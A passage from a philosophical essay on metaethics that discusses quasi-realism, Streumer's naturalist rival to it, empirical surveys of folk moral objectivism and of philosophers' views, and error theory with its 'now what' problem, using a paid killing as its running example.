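Blackburn takes "It would have been wrong whatever anyone thought" to be another moral claim, though it sounds like a theory about where wrongness comes from. On his reading, it expresses disapproval of killing strangers for money even in circumstances where nobody disapproves of it. Most of us have this attitude. When we imagine a society that has come to admire paid killers, we still object to the killings and to the admirers. Blackburn also denies that our disapproval makes cruelty wrong. We disapprove of cruelty because of what it does to its victims, and that is what we should mention if someone asks what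 makes it wrong.

Under the thin notion of truth, anyone who condemns the shooting can also call that condemnation true. Quasi-realists treat "fact", "property" and "belief" in the same way, so they can say that it is a fact that the shooting was wrong, and that the brother believes it.

On this reading, "murder is bad" passes the first two of the three tests, since it is true and would be true whatever anyone thought. But expressivism alone doesn't establish this. Köhler points out that a theory of what moral claims mean can show only that it makes sense to say these things. To show that they are true, we have to make a moral argument, for example that the woman's terror would have been no less terrible if everyone had approved of it. This won't satisfy anyone who hoped for support from outside morality, but a quasi-realist thinks there is no position outside morality from which to justify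 moral claims.

Expressivists can handle the third test the same way. "He ought not to shoot her, even though he doesn't care" can express a plan for what to do in the situation of a man who doesn't care. The brother can therefore sincerely say that the killer has overwhelming reason to stop. But the killer has a different plan, and an expressivist who calls that plan wrong is relying on her own.

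### Could I be mistaken?

Thin truth doesn't explain how people can doubt their own moral views. If I think eating meat is wrong, I can add that this is a fact and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. But I can also think that *I* might be mistaken, and it is hard to see what attitude that expresses. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2022) quotes Blackburn's admission that this is "the hardest context of all" for an expressivist.

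Blackburn proposes that when I say I may be wrong about meat, I mean that I might change my mind if I had more of the qualities I admire: knowledge, sensitivity, imagination, maturity and coherence. I know that people who lack these qualities often have bad opinions, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to think that I was exempt.

This covers most of the doubts people have, but Andy Egan objected in 2007 that it doesn't cover all of them. If an opinion of mine would survive every improvement in me, I can't make sense of its still being mistaken on Blackburn's account. Yet I can make sense of other people being mistaken in this way. Even if the killer's approval of paid killing would survive every improvement in him, I still think he is wrong. So the account is smug after all, because it seems to exempt me from a kind of error that threatens everyone else.

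Gamester tries to rescue Blackburn's proposal by appealing to indeterminacy. He argues that when two reasonable moral outlooks disagree at the most basic level, it may be indeterminate which is correct. If so, my outlook has no privilege over a reasonable opponent's. This removes the smugness, but it leaves some of our deepest moral questions without a definite answer. The result also depends heavily on who counts as reasonable. If the killer does, it may be indeterminate whether he did wrong. If he doesn't, the expressivist will presumably need further moral argument to defend calling him unreasonable.

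### If expressivists sound like realists, are they realists?

Salinger describes a dilemma that the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin posed for expressivists. Their theory fails if it can't make sense of everything people ordinarily say about morality, but if it can, it is no longer an alternative to realism.

The standard reply is that expressivists, unlike realists, think a moral judgment is ultimately something like disapproval or a plan. Blackburn and Gibbard add that the two sides also explain moral judgments differently. A realist starts with the wrongness of the shooting and explains our opinions as responses to it. Blackburn and Gibbard start with people's feelings about ordinary events and the usefulness of coordinating those feelings, and they bring in talk of moral facts only at the end.

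Golub, in *Expressivism and realist explanations*, doubts that this divides expressivists from all realists. Once we understand "fact" in the thin way, an expressivist can say that we condemn genocide because it is wrong. She can't say that moral words came into use because they helped people keep track of moral facts, but most non-naturalist realists don't say that either.

Some realists hold views very close to expressivism. Quasi-realists can accept nearly everything in Parfit's and Scanlon's modest view of moral truths, and in Dworkin's view that people can defend moral objectivity only by moral argument. In *Metasemantics, Moral Realism and Moral Doctrines*, Tiefensee argues that such realists need a theory like expressivism, because they have given up the usual realist explanation of how moral words get their meaning and must replace it.

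So the collapse, if it is one, does expressivists little harm. It would show that they can keep every part of realism that doesn't depend on an ambitious view of what exists. Enoch, who takes moral facts to be a real addition to the world, would say that he didn't mean thin facts.

### Streumer's two communities

Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, poses a more surprising threat to quasi-realism by arguing that naturalists can copy everything quasi-realists do. He means naturalists such as Boyd, Railton and Jackson, who think that we could also pick out wrongness using descriptive words. Their critics often charge them with relativism, as Horgan and Timmons did when they imagined two planets whose conflicting moral claims might both be true.

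Streumer starts from the old subjectivist view that "wrong" stands for the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. This view seems hopelessly relativist, and it implies that the brother and the client were talking past each other. Streumer then makes two changes to it.

First, he changes the user from the person who made a moral claim to the person *assessing* it. When the brother considers the client's claim that the shooting wasn't wrong, "wrong" stands for what the brother disapproves of, so the claim is false. The same claim is true when the client considers it, because "wrong" then stands for what the client disapproves of. So each man thinks he is right and the other is mistaken, just as he would if they were expressing their attitudes.

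Second, Streumer extends the account to the claims that make morality sound objective. Blackburn takes "It would have been wrong whatever anyone thought" to express disapproval that also covers circumstances in which people think differently. Streumer's naturalist says instead that the sentence ascribes a property to the shooting, and that the shooting has this property if the assessor disapproves of it in that way. Most of us do, so most of us can call the sentence true. Similarly, the naturalist can count "I might be mistaken" as true if the assessor approves of being willing to revise his attitudes in the light of new information.

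Unlike expressivism, this view doesn't need a thin notion of truth, because it takes moral sentences to express ordinary beliefs that can be true in the ordinary way. For the same reason it largely avoids the Frege-Geach problem, though its defenders may still have to explain why disapproval excludes tolerance.

Streumer imagines two communities to show how little now separates expressivism from his version of naturalism. Expressivism is true of one community and his naturalism is true of the other, but they are otherwise alike. Suppose you belong to one of them and want to know which. People in both have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and draw the same inferences. Asking them whether lying is wrong *because* they disapprove of it wouldn't help, since people in both would say no and give another reason, such as that lying undermines trust.

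You might try to tell the two communities apart by what moves people to act. In the expressivist community, people who think that lying is wrong disapprove of it, while in the other they only *believe* that they disapprove of it. But people are seldom wrong about what they disapprove of, and expressivists have to allow that moral judgments sometimes fail to motivate, so the difference would be hard to detect. Asking the communities' philosophers wouldn't settle the question either, since they would be as divided as ours are.

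Streumer suggests that the difference between the two views may not matter philosophically, and that we could leave it to linguists. He thinks it matters more that, on both views, a moral judgment can be correct from one person's perspective while the opposite judgment is correct from another's. The quasi-realist moves make this hard to notice from within one's own perspective. He admits that realists like Enoch may instead conclude that if these moves can make even the view that "wrong" means "disapproved of by me" sound objective, perhaps they never made expressivism objective either.

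That suspicion is reasonable. The moves let people talk as if there were a standard above their attitudes, but they do so by drawing on more of those attitudes. The brother can sincerely say that the shooting would have been wrong whatever the client thought, that this is a fact, and that the client's perspective is mistaken. If the client's attitudes are as firm and well organised as the brother's, the client can say the same things about the brother.

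## Do ordinary speakers mean their moral claims objectively?

When the woman's brother says that the shooting was wrong, he may mean that it broke a standard that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. If he does, and no such standard exists, his claim is false. Error theorists argue roughly this way. If he means something weaker, his claim could be true without an objective standard.

Realists also appeal to what ordinary people think. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019) describes a common argument that people experience morality as objective, so we should presume that it is objective until somebody shows otherwise. Even most opponents of realism have accepted that this puts them at a disadvantage. But hardly anybody had asked ordinary people about their views until the 2000s.

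### Bank robbery, pyjamas and Frank Sinatra

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements. Some were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles). Others concerned ethics (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad), social convention (wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong) or taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion.

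The experimenters then chose five statements, two of them ethical, on which a student had a firm view, and told the student that someone else had disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken.

Students scored 3 for objectivity if they called a statement true or false and thought that one side must be mistaken. They scored 1 if they called it an opinion and thought that perhaps neither side was mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer, instead of choosing between truth and opinion. The averages were then 2.60 for ethics and 2.70 for facts, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

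These averages conceal large differences between moral issues.

| Ethical statement about | Called it true (first experiment) | Said there can be a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank | 61% | 83% |
| Cheating in a lifeguard exam | 58% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination | 54% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death | 8% | 17% |
| Stem cell research | 2% | 24% |
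| Abortion | 2% | 22% |

The statement closest to the paid killing was that opening fire on a crowd is bad. Students agreed with it almost as strongly as the scale allowed, but only 68% called it true, and the rest called it an opinion. Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 in the second, gave the same kind of answer about all eight ethical statements.

Students who based their ethics on a divine being gave more objective answers than those who didn't. But so did students who thought that every good person on earth shares their ethical beliefs, so religion wasn't the only source of objectivism.

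### What the answers measure

Someone can call a statement true without thinking it is stance-independent. In the first experiment, 80% of students called a statement about red lights true, and 86% said the same of one about driving on the left. Both figures are higher than for any of the ethical statements, even though traffic rules depend on human agreement.

The question about disagreement is better, but Pölzler and Wright point out a similar flaw in it. Suppose an American student thinks an act is wrong if her culture condemns it. If another American denies that robbing a bank is wrong, she will say he is mistaken, because their culture condemns bank robbery. Her answer counts as objectivist, although she thinks wrongness depends on what people believe.

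Participants may also confuse objectivity with universality. One person might hold everyone to the rule against murder and still think the rule comes from human feeling. Another might think it is objectively true that right and wrong vary between cultures. Goodwin and Darley drew this distinction, but participants answering quickly may not.

Students who called a moral statement "true" may also have meant only that they were sure of it. Goodwin and Darley reply that students were sure of some of their tastes too. Average agreement with one taste statement was 5.52 out of 6, but 88% called it an opinion. This shows that the students could tell certainty from objectivity. Certainty may still have influenced their answers, because students who agreed more strongly with an ethical statement also tended to treat it as more objective.

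The wish to show moral seriousness is harder to rule out. Calling the wrongness of a mass shooting "an opinion" can sound dismissive, so a participant may choose "true" to condemn the shooting. Someone who wants to seem tolerant may call a claim about abortion an opinion. In an experiment in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants gave different answers when trying to impress someone who agreed with them than when trying to impress someone who disagreed. But merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them made no difference, so it is unclear how much such motives affect ordinary surveys.

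According to *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, answers also depend on whether the two parties to a disagreement are similar or dissimilar. One explanation is that people become relativists when they think about distant cultures, and another is that they doubt whether an outsider has understood the question. *Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) tested the second explanation with disagreements about harmful actions, some of them involving an alien. Participants gave objectivist answers at high rates when the study controlled for what they assumed about the alien's understanding of the harm. Murder is a harmful action, so this result may be more relevant to it than answers about stem cells are.

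Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley later found two similar patterns. People treat condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good deeds, and they treat a moral statement as more objective if they think most others agree with it. We should therefore expect people to rate "murder is bad" among the most objective moral statements. Such a rating would be harder to interpret, because participants could be taking agreement as evidence of an objective truth or simply confusing the two.

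### A survey with lessons

Pölzler and Wright tried to remove these confusions by teaching participants what the questions meant. They recruited 172 people, a mix of students at the College of Charleston and workers on Amazon's MTurk platform. They discarded the answers of 55, including people who rushed, failed attention checks or copied their explanations from Wikipedia. The other 117 learned to distinguish moral claims from claims about the nature of morality, and took tests on the difference.

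In one task, participants first considered two people from the same culture who disagreed about a moral matter. Those who said that only one of them was right then considered two people from different cultures, each of whom agreed with the majority in their own culture. Those who again said that only one was right considered a last case, in which God had given two people different commands. Pölzler and Wright classified participants as secular realists only if they said in all three cases that only one person was right. They classified people who thought morality depends on God's will as theistic realists.

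Participants answered questions about morality in general and about particular moral statements, such as the statement that men who violently punish their children are cruel. They gave anti-realist answers to 77% of the general questions and 89% of the questions about particular statements. According to most of these answers, moral truth depends on what a culture or an individual believes. Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist.

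Much of the contrast with earlier research comes from the follow-up questions. Pölzler and Wright also scored the answers about particular statements the older way, counting as a realist everyone who said that only one of two people from the same culture was right. The realist share then rose from 11% to 40%, which supports their complaint that earlier studies mistook cultural relativists for realists.

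Pölzler and Wright's own figures may instead understate realism. Most tasks offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones. Every recruitment method favoured people willing to spend about 45 minutes on abstract questions. The statements also left out murder and rape, which Pölzler and Wright admit may have lowered the share of realist answers.

Participants' answers also changed with the wording. When choosing between written-out theories, 30% chose the view that moral sentences only express attitudes, but only 3% picked exclamations when asked what morality most resembles. Similarly, 7% accepted the theory that an act is wrong only if the individual believes it is, but 28% compared morality to personal taste. Many participants probably had no settled view. Pölzler and Wright suggest that people may form definite opinions about moral objectivity only while learning about it.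 If so, the lessons may have helped create the opinions the survey recorded.

Some realists would say that surveys are irrelevant. David Brink wrote that he was describing what moral thought and practice presuppose, not predicting "the likely results of a Gallup poll." People do argue about right and wrong as if there were correct answers, but quasi-realists expect this too, so the practice doesn't show that moral words refer to stance-independent facts.

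Pölzler and Wright found that participants gave mostly anti-realist answers even about the moral statements they agreed with most strongly. The participants evidently saw no conflict between condemning an act and denying that an objective standard condemns it. If objectivity were part of what "wrong" means, as the error theorist claims, they would be contradicting themselves. People sometimes contradict themselves without noticing, but the error theorist needs a reason to think these participants did.

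### From the word "ought" to the facts

Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, argues from the ordinary meaning of "ought" to a conclusion about what moral facts are. He thinks that ordinary people distinguish what is from what ought to be. He uses the name "folk moral semantics" for the view that, by definition, the moral "ought" is not purely descriptive. In outline, his argument is this:

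1. If a fact is natural, we can state what it is entirely in the language of psychology and the natural sciences.
2. Whatever we can state in that language, we can state in descriptive language.
3. If we can state a fact entirely in descriptive language, it is a descriptive fact.
4. On folk moral semantics, facts about what people morally ought to do are not descriptive facts.
5. So on folk moral semantics, those facts are not natural facts.

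The argument is valid, and Tisthammer makes the first and third steps true by definition. He also stipulates that psychology studies only descriptive facts. Sturgeon would object to that, since he thought a person's depravity can help explain their actions. Väyrynen points out that natural properties may outnumber our words, but Tisthammer replies that "can state" doesn't mean "can state in practice". Nobody can write out every digit of an irrational number, but each digit is still a numeral from 0 to 9.

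The fourth step is the weakest, because it infers the nature of a fact from the meaning of a word. Tisthammer accepts that "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, and he allows that some descriptive quality might belong to all and only the acts that people ought to do. A naturalist like Boyd can accept both points. To rule out Boyd's view, Tisthammer needs ordinary speakers to mean that nobody could fully state the fact itself in descriptive words.

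Tisthammer offers no survey showing that ordinary speakers use "ought" in his folk sense, and Pölzler and Wright's results give some reason to doubt that they do. Many of their participants said that wrongness depends on what a culture or an individual believes. Facts about what people believe are psychological, so by his definitions they are natural. If such answers directly showed what people mean by "ought", many people would not be using the word in his folk sense.

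But people's answers don't directly show what they mean by moral words. People who believed that water was an element were still talking about water. Similarly, a person might believe that wrongness is objective, or that it depends on culture, and be mistaken about its nature while still referring to it.

Tisthammer's conclusion is conditional. He accepts that naturalists may use "ought" in another sense, but warns that they may then not be discussing the same thing as everyone else. Even if he is right about the ordinary sense, it doesn't follow that any non-natural moral facts exist. An error theorist could accept all five steps and still deny that such facts exist.

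### What philosophers think

In 2020 the PhilPapers project invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who publish in English to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. 69% favoured cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs, and 21% favoured non-cognitivism.

| View of morality | Accepted or leaned towards it |
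|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |
| Other | 18% |

In total, 1,067 respondents favoured moral realism and only 335 favoured theism, so at least 732 realists were not theists. Philosophers are therefore far from agreeing on Craig's premise that there would be no objective morality without God.

The survey measured support for "moral realism", but not for the view that moral facts have authority over people who don't care about them. Railton, for example, is a naturalist realist, but he thinks that a knave may have no reason to do what morality requires. The 62% figure therefore does not show that most philosophers believe in an objective standard of "ought".

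Expert opinion can show that realism and each of its main rivals are serious views, and that someone who thinks one of them obviously false has probably missed something. It is weaker evidence that a view is true. Philosophers read many of the same books and learn from one another, so their opinions are not fully independent. Fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and they may not be typical. Philosophers also cannot check their theories of morality against an agreed result, as engineers can by seeing whether a bridge stands.

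*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a study of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. They may be right, but they have a stake in the answer because they have had that training themselves.

Philosophers agree much more about some moral verdicts than about what supports them. *The Scope of Moral Disagreement and the Conciliationist Case for Moral Skepticism* reports two later surveys in which most respondents were again realists, but a substantial minority were not. In the smaller survey, all 48 ethicists said it is immoral to imprison or kill people for their religious beliefs. The anti-realists among them evidently didn't think they had to believe in objective moral truths to say so.

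## If there is no objective "ought", are all moral claims false?

An error theorist would say that all 48 ethicists who condemned killing people for their religious beliefs were mistaken. On this view, people who condemn a killing are trying to state a fact, but there is no such fact.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie named the error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which opens with "There are no objective values." Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, divides the theory into two premises. The first is that moral claims essentially presuppose an authority that holds over people regardless of what they want. The second is that nothing has this authority. If both are true, "he ought not to have shot her" is false, however many people agree with it.

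A whole community can make this kind of mistake without noticing. *The Myth of Morality* (Joyce 2001) gives the example of *tapu*, a Polynesian idea of forbiddenness that involved a pollution believed to pass from objects to people by contact and to be removable by ritual washing. A European visitor could have learned which acts the islanders called tapu, but he would have denied that any of them were, because there is no such pollution. European chemists of the time made a similar mistake when they agreed that flames released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist.

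### Mackie's two arguments

Mackie argued first from disagreement. Some societies approve of monogamy and others don't. He thought this was probably because each society came to approve of the way its members already lived, not because one had detected a moral fact about marriage that the others had missed. Realists reply that such societies may share deeper principles and apply them to different circumstances. The argument does little against "murder is bad", because hardly anyone disputes that claim.

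His better-known argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning "qualities or relations of a very strange sort, utterly different from anything else", and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* points out that the second complaint depends on the first, since only strange properties would require a strange faculty.

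Mackie illustrated the strangeness with the views of two earlier philosophers. Plato thought that anyone who grasped the Form of the Good would be drawn to pursue it. Samuel Clarke, writing in the early eighteenth century, thought that a situation could have a demand for a certain action built into it. Clarke's version is easier to take seriously, because the demand could exist even if the killer ignored it.

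Mackie accepted that some requirements don't depend on what people want. He denied only that any requirements "simply are there, in the nature of things". He agreed it is natural to say that a stranger's agony gives me a reason to help, even if I have no desire to. But he thought such reasons come from institutions, in a broad sense that covers chess, promising and much of morality. People made these institutions, and nobody is logically committed to joining them.

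Mackie also had some sympathy with Craig's premise that there would be no objective morality without God. *Atheism and Moral Scepticism* (Smith, 2009) quotes him as saying that objective values would be so odd that they probably could not have arisen "without an all-powerful god to create them". Craig infers from objective values that God exists, while Mackie, an atheist, rejected objective values.

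### Joyce on reasons and Olson on favouring

Richard Joyce replaces the vague complaint of "queerness" with a claim about reasons. He argues that if the killer ought not to shoot, then the killer has a reason not to shoot that doesn't depend on what he wants. Otherwise the killer could admit that shooting her is wrong and add that its wrongness doesn't matter to him. But on Joyce's account, a person has a reason to do something only if a better-informed and more rational version of him would want him to do it, and what that version wants depends on what the actual person is like. So no reason applies to everyone regardless of what they are like, as moral claims require.

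Joyce concludes that "the shooting was wrong" is untrue, even of a killer who does have a reason to stop, because the sentence implies that he would have had one whatever he was like. Bernard Williams held a similar view of reasons, but he thought we could still call a man cruel even if he had no reason to stop.

Jonas Olson, a more recent error theorist, considers four versions of the queerness argument and keeps one. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Error Theory* sets it out, in outline, like this:

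1. If there are moral facts, then some facts count in favour of acting in certain ways, and do so irreducibly. This means that their favouring an act doesn't consist in the act's satisfying a desire, complying with a rule or fulfilling a role.
2. Irreducible favouring is queer.
3. So moral facts would be queer.

On this account, the woman's wish to live would have to count against shooting her, and nothing further would explain why.

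Olson admits that a non-naturalist may reasonably find nothing queer in that. To break the tie, he argues that we can explain why people make moral judgments without supposing that any are true, so the simpler view is that there are no moral facts. The reviewer suspects that the argument then no longer depends on queerness. Morton and Sampson (2014), in *Parsimony and the Argument from Queerness*, also conclude that the best version of the argument rests on simplicity, and they think it is not a serious problem for non-naturalists. The appeal to simplicity works well against someone who believes in moral facts only because they would explain our moral judgments. Enoch believes in them because he thinks nobody can deliberate without them, so a different argument is needed against him.

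### Is murder then permitted?

If "it was wrong to shoot her" is false, then it was not wrong to shoot her. It seems to follow that the killer was permitted to do it. This would be appalling, and it would contradict the view that all moral claims are false, since "he was permitted to shoot her" is itself a moral claim.

Error theorists accept that the shooting was not wrong but deny that this made it permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "that's not wrong" implies in ordinary conversation that the act is at least all right, because nobody is wondering whether morality is an illusion. When somebody is, the implication no longer holds. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, credits Pigden with the underlying point that an act may have no moral status at all. Similarly, the number seven isn't guilty of anything, but it would be odd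 to call it innocent.

One complication is a standard puzzle that Berker (2019) mentions in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*. Logicians usually define "permitted" and "required" in terms of each other, so that an act is permitted whenever there is no requirement not to do it. Russell's models work this way, but each contains at least one ideal world, and an error theorist thinks that no world is ideal. They can say that an act is required only if there are ideal worlds and it happens in all of them, and permitted only if it happens in at least one. If there are no ideal worlds, then nothing is required or permitted.

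If "permitted" just means "not forbidden", error theorists do have to say that the killer was permitted to fire. But then the police are equally permitted to stop him, and he can't complain that they are violating his rights.

### Can morality do without the authority?

Berker argues that Mackie never held that all moral claims are false. By Berker's count, Mackie writes 46 times in his chapter "The Subjectivity of Values" that there are no objective values, and never writes that there are no moral values. Later in the book Mackie defends a moral theory of his own, which Harman joked was like disproving God's existence and then asking whether God is wise and loving. On Berker's reading, Mackie was consistent, because he thought that people create morality and are mistaken only in believing that they found it.

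Whatever Mackie meant, to establish the first premise the error theorist has to show that the meaning of moral claims includes the assumption that morality has authority over everyone. It isn't enough that most people make this assumption, since they could be as wrong about it as people once were about water.

Finlay, who agrees that nothing has such authority, compares morality with motion. An object moves only relative to something else, but people long believed that motion was absolute. Suppose an ancient sailor sees one ship at anchor and another adrift, and says that the second has moved. He is right, even if he believes that motion is absolute. He overlooks the frame of reference because everyone around him shares it. Finlay thinks people overlook their moral standards in the same way. He thinks that what they say is still true when they call the shooting wrong, because it violates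 the standards they are applying.

Joyce replies that we can drop absolute motion and go on talking about motion much as before, but that "wrong" would lose its point without authority. He thinks "wrong" is more like "witch", since people stopped calling women witches once they decided that no one had magical powers. To test whether an assumption is essential to a word, he asks whether we would still translate a foreign word by ours if its users rejected the assumption. If a community condemned and punished paid killing as we do, but thought that a killer who doesn't care has no reason to refrain, most of us would surely translate their word as "wrong" and say that they had an unusual theory of reasons. We already treat Railton this way, and Foot when she compared morality with etiquette. Their critics thought they were mistaken about morality, not that they were talking about something else.

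Joyce's own advice makes his case harder to defend. As Finlay notes, Joyce wants people to keep using moral language as a useful fiction because it does something valuable. If moral language can do that without anybody believing in the authority, then referring to the authority is not its only purpose.

Error theorists also appeal to how people blame a killer who doesn't care. Joyce takes this to show that the people blaming him think he ignored a reason that applied to him. Finlay answers that we don't usually blame people for ignoring reasons of prudence, so ignoring a reason can't be enough to explain blame. We may simply be responding to the killer's bad character, shown by his indifference to things that matter to us.

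Olson's better objection is that if moral claims are always relative to a standard, then "the standard that condemns paid killing is the correct one" seems to mean only that it is correct by that standard. That is trivial, but the people who say it don't think so. The reviewer replies that they may be asking which standard best fits their deepest values, which they could get wrong. This reply works for someone who is unsure of his own values. It works less well when the brother and the killer disagree, because the brother thinks the killer's deepest values are themselves the problem. The comparison with motion is also weakest here. Two observers stop arguing about which ship moved once they learn that they are using different frames of reference, but the brother would keep arguing after learning that he and the killer use different standards.

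In *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, Bloomfield objects that Joyce starts from a modern and peculiarly social idea of morality, so his argument might leave older ideas untouched even if it succeeds. David Lewis thought the dispute might have no answer. He said that Mackie was right, strictly speaking, that nothing fully deserves the name "value", but that loosely speaking we can give the name to whatever comes closest. He called the choice between these ways of speaking "mainly a matter of temperament". The survey evidence favours speaking loosely, because many people condemned acts while denying that those acts were wrong by any objective standard.

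### Reasons for belief and for prudence

The second premise also has critics, who argue that it would abolish much more than morality. Suppose a juror has watched a video of the shooting and heard the killer confess. She has a reason to believe that he fired, even if she is fond of him and would much rather not believe it. The critics then argue as follows:

1. If no reason can bind people whatever they want, the juror has no such reason.
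2. She obviously does have one.
3. So some reasons do bind people whatever they want, and we can't reject moral reasons just for being of that kind.

Philosophers call this a parity or "companions in guilt" argument. It is especially awkward for error theorists, because they offer reasons to believe their theory.

Olson answers that evidence isn't normative. The video is evidence because it reliably indicates that the man fired, as smoke indicates fire. The juror also has a reason to believe what the video indicates if she wants to know the truth or has taken on the role of a juror, and reasons that come from aims and roles aren't queer. His critics respond that we would think just as badly of a bystander who ignored the video but had neither the aim nor the role. If our criticism of killers shows that moral claims presuppose irreducible reasons, our criticism of the bystander seems to show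 that claims about belief do too.

Another reply is to reject fewer reasons. Rowland suggests in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory* that we deny only irreducible second-personal reasons, which depend on one person's standing to make demands of another. Reasons for belief aren't of this kind, so the juror still has hers. But this version allows that there may be other irreducible reasons, and the woman's wish to live might be one of them. To rule out moral truth, its defender has to show that moral claims are always about demands, and "it was bad that she died" doesn't seem to be about anyone's demands.

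*Prudential Parity Objections to the Moral Error Theory* extends the dispute to prudence. A twenty-year-old smoker who doesn't care about his health at sixty still seems to have a reason to quit. Joyce can say that a better-informed version of him would probably want him to. Mackie could have said that this reason also comes from an institution, because he thought that even our habit of treating someone as the same person over time was something people had built. An error theorist can hold all this consistently, but he can no longer present morality as the one strange exception in an otherwise sensible world.

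Even so, the parity argument doesn't give the killer a reason to stop. The juror could be required to follow the evidence regardless of what she wants, even if nothing requires the killer to stop.

### Bad, but not wrong

Joyce and Olson direct their arguments at reasons and duties, which "murder is bad" doesn't mention. Townend uses this difference to develop a theory he calls purely evaluative moral realism. He holds that there are moral facts, but that all of them are about what is good or bad and none entails an authoritative reason or "ought". On this view, it is a fact that the shooting was bad, but not that it was wrong or that the killer had a duty not to do it.

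The main obstacle is the buck-passing account, a popular theory that something is bad just if it has features that give people reasons to avoid or oppose it. If so, nothing can be bad without the reasons that error theorists reject. Townend answers by imagining a world with happy egrets in which no one who can act for reasons ever exists. He says the birds' happiness is good, though it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A buck-passer could reply that it would give a reason to anyone who arrived and could affect it. But we can apparently judge the egrets' world to be good before asking what a visitor ought to do there, and that is enough for Townend's argument.

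Townend also considers whether badness might be queer in its own right. Reasons seem to belong to particular people, so a reason that applies to everyone regardless of their aims looks suspicious. A fact about how bad something is needn't belong to anybody, any more than a fact about its weight does. He leaves open what badness is, which could be a basic non-natural property, or consist in frustrating some end, or depend on how things go for creatures that can feel. The last account would suit the shooting well, though he only sketches it.

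Critics say morality has to guide action. Townend replies that it still can, because anyone who cares about what is good or bad has an ordinary reason not to shoot strangers, much as people who want to see the Parthenon have a reason to go to Greece. The killer doesn't care, so he has no reason of this kind. So if badness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, "murder is bad" passes the first two tests but fails the third, and "nobody ought to murder" holds only as advice to people who already care.

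That is a large loss for anyone who thinks morality consists of duties, and the theory rules out strict versions of that view. Townend argues only that his theory is a live option, not that it is true. If he is right, someone could accept everything Joyce and Olson say about reasons without being an error theorist. He seems to be right about this, provided the buck-passing account is false.

### What should an error theorist say about murder?

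Chemists who stopped believing in phlogiston stopped talking about it. Moral talk is harder to give up, because people use it to make decisions and to coordinate. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, call the problem of what to do with moral talk the "after error" question, and others call it the "now what" problem.

*The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory* introduces the problem with a story. Errol has just finished a dissertation that he believes proves there are no objective moral truths. He finds his friend Rachel horrified by a news report about a serial rapist and murderer. She might say that what the man did was wrong, and look to Errol to agree.

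Abolitionists think Errol should give up moral language, since he believes that what Rachel said is false. He can still say that he is horrified too and wants the man caught. Philosophers are still developing this view, and the University of Edinburgh's page *Ethan Moore* lists a practical guide to abolitionism among Moore's current projects. By giving up moral claims, some people would also lose arguments they value. Smith, who thinks atheists should regard their moral beliefs as unjustified, argues that they could then no longer endorse the argument that a good God would not allow so much evil.

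Olson doubts that moral language does more harm than good. He recommends that error theorists keep making and sincerely believing moral judgments in daily life, while remaining sceptical when they do philosophy, because he thinks moral belief helps people resist temptation. On this view, Errol should sincerely agree with Rachel, then deny the claim when he returns to philosophy. It is odd to advise someone to believe what he has concluded is false, although people do manage to hold beliefs that conflict with their theories. Moore evidently disputes the benefit as well, since one of his forthcoming papers is called "Why Error Theorists Don't Need Moral Commitment Devices".

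Joyce's fictionalism avoids the false belief. Errol says "Yes, it was wrong" the way people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, and if someone seriously asks whether he believes it, he says no. Olson objects that people would have to keep resisting the tendency to believe what they were saying. A fiction may also be too weak to restrain people. A man who is tempted to kill for a large fee, and knows that the rule against killing is make-believe, may decide to stop pretending.

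The remaining proposals would replace moral judgments with something free of error. Errol could use "wrong" to express his disapproval, as expressivists think everyone already does, or to state a natural fact, such as what the killing did to its victims. Though other philosophers disagree, *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* argues that both are kinds of abolitionism, because either way Errol gives up his moral judgments. But if Finlay is right about what moral claims mean, Errol doesn't need a replacement, because Rachel's claim was a true one about the standards the murder violated.

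Each of these proposals tells Errol what he *should* do, and an error theorist has to explain that "should". The usual answer is that it is prudential, meaning that it concerns which policy would serve people's interests. Joyce can say this because he believes in reasons that depend on what people want. McPherson and Plunkett point out that some error theorists reject authoritative norms of every kind, and a few may reject normative facts altogether. These philosophers can predict what would happen if people stopped calling murder wrong, but they can't say that those effects would be a reason to stop or to carry on.
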